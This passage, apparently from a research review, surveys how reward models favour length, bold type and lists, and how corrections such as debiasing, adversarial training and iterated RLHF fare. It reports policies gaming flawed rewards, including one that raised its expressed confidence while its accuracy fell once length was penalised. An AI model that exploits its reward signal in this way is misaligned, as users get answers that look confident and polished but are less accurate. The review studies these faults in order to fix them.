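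They claim to prove that this removes any causal effect of artefacts on the label. But headings still predict the winner whenever both responses are on topic, and a capable reward model could learn to use them only in those cases.

Correcting the reward model raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, although its accuracy on reasoning fell by 4 points. Liu and colleagues then trained Gemma 2 9B with DPO on its own responses, using labels from either the ordinary or the corrected reward model. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 33.5% with the ordinary model and 52.5% with the corrected one, and answers shortened from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from quality, reached 48.3%, so correcting length accounts for most of the improvement. The policies trained on fixed responses, and Liu and colleagues did not test PPO.

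Singhal and colleagues had tried a simpler version of the idea with PPO, with mixed results. On WebGPT, pairing responses with responses to other, randomly chosen prompts lowered the reward model's correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.35, and the PPO-trained model's answers fell from 230 to 139 tokens. On RLCD, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43, but the answers grew from 94 to 112 tokens.

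Zhang and colleagues instead trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, and then discarded the formatting output. The preference for bold type fell from 89% to 50.5%, and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench. Deleting every pair that contained either feature reduced the bias about as much, but it removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected reward model.

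Later methods target a wider range of faults. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for responses that fool the reward model and adds them to its training data. This made the reward model harder to exploit and improved the resulting policies. *HARVE* (2026) edits a reward model's final layer without retraining the model, and improved resistance to 13 kinds of exploitation across eight reward models.

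Length bias also depends on how the policy uses a corrected reward. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) used a reward model trained to counteract length bias. Policies that learned directly from the model's scores showed no trend towards favouring length, but DPO policies trained on pairs made from those scores did. A pair shows which response scored higher but not by how much, so converting scores to pairs may bring the bias back. This is a point in favour of methods such as PPO that use the score itself.

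### When removing one bias strengthens another

Reducing a reward model's preference for one stylistic feature can increase its preference for another. OffsetBias, one of the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested, is a corrected version of another model they tested. The correction lowered the preference for bold type from 95.5% to 77.5% but raised the preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%.

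In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, an on-policy method, and subtracted a penalty for every token from the reward. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA's factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy earned reward by sounding certain once length was penalised. Shorter answers also leave less room to hedge or to recall relevant facts, which could explain part of the rise in confidence and the fall in accuracy.

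They also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses can't establish whether the correction worked. Their proof varies only the starting policy, keeping the test data, reward model and correction the same. Every test on the fixed data gives the same result for all four policies, yet training improves one cleanly, improves another while strengthening a second bias, and makes the other two worse. Checking the trained policy's own responses for several features can distinguish these outcomes. None of the 30 bias-correction papers they surveyed reports enough of this evidence.

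Offline corrections have the same weakness. In *BA-DPO*, a length penalty removed 77–89% of the extra length that DPO had added, but the policy then preferred the shorter response on pairs that differed in length.

### Retraining on the policy's new responses

Defenders of on-policy training can reply that developers can retrain a faulty reward model on new labels for the policy's latest responses. If a policy starts filling its answers with bold type, a fixed dataset may contain no similar answers, so developers couldn't use it to detect the excess.

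Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, provide the best evidence for this reply. They ran four rounds of RLHF with a small Pythia policy. In each round, the latest policy wrote new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a large gold reward model labelled them. They then trained a smaller reward model on the labels and used PPO to train a policy against it. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, and the gold score rose. Training each reward model on the pairs from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest pairs.

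The gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four rounds under every design. Continuing from the previous round's policy often failed to undo early over-optimisation, while starting again from the original fine-tuned model was more reliable. Moya and colleagues similarly found that ties worked better for training a new model than for repairing one that had already learned the style.

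Wolf and colleagues did not measure style. As in Tang and colleagues' experiments, any stylistic preference of the gold model counted as quality. Judging by the Chatbot Arena votes, human labellers may also reward some of these stylistic habits.

The reply also depends on the new responses getting new labels. Zhang and colleagues' iterative DPO and PPO runs generated fresh responses throughout, but the same biased reward model scored them all, and the use of bold type kept increasing. DPO can train on newly labelled pairs, just as PPO can train against a newly fitted reward model. To test the reply properly, people would need to relabel a policy's responses over several rounds while researchers track its formatting, tone and length, and nobody appears to have done this.
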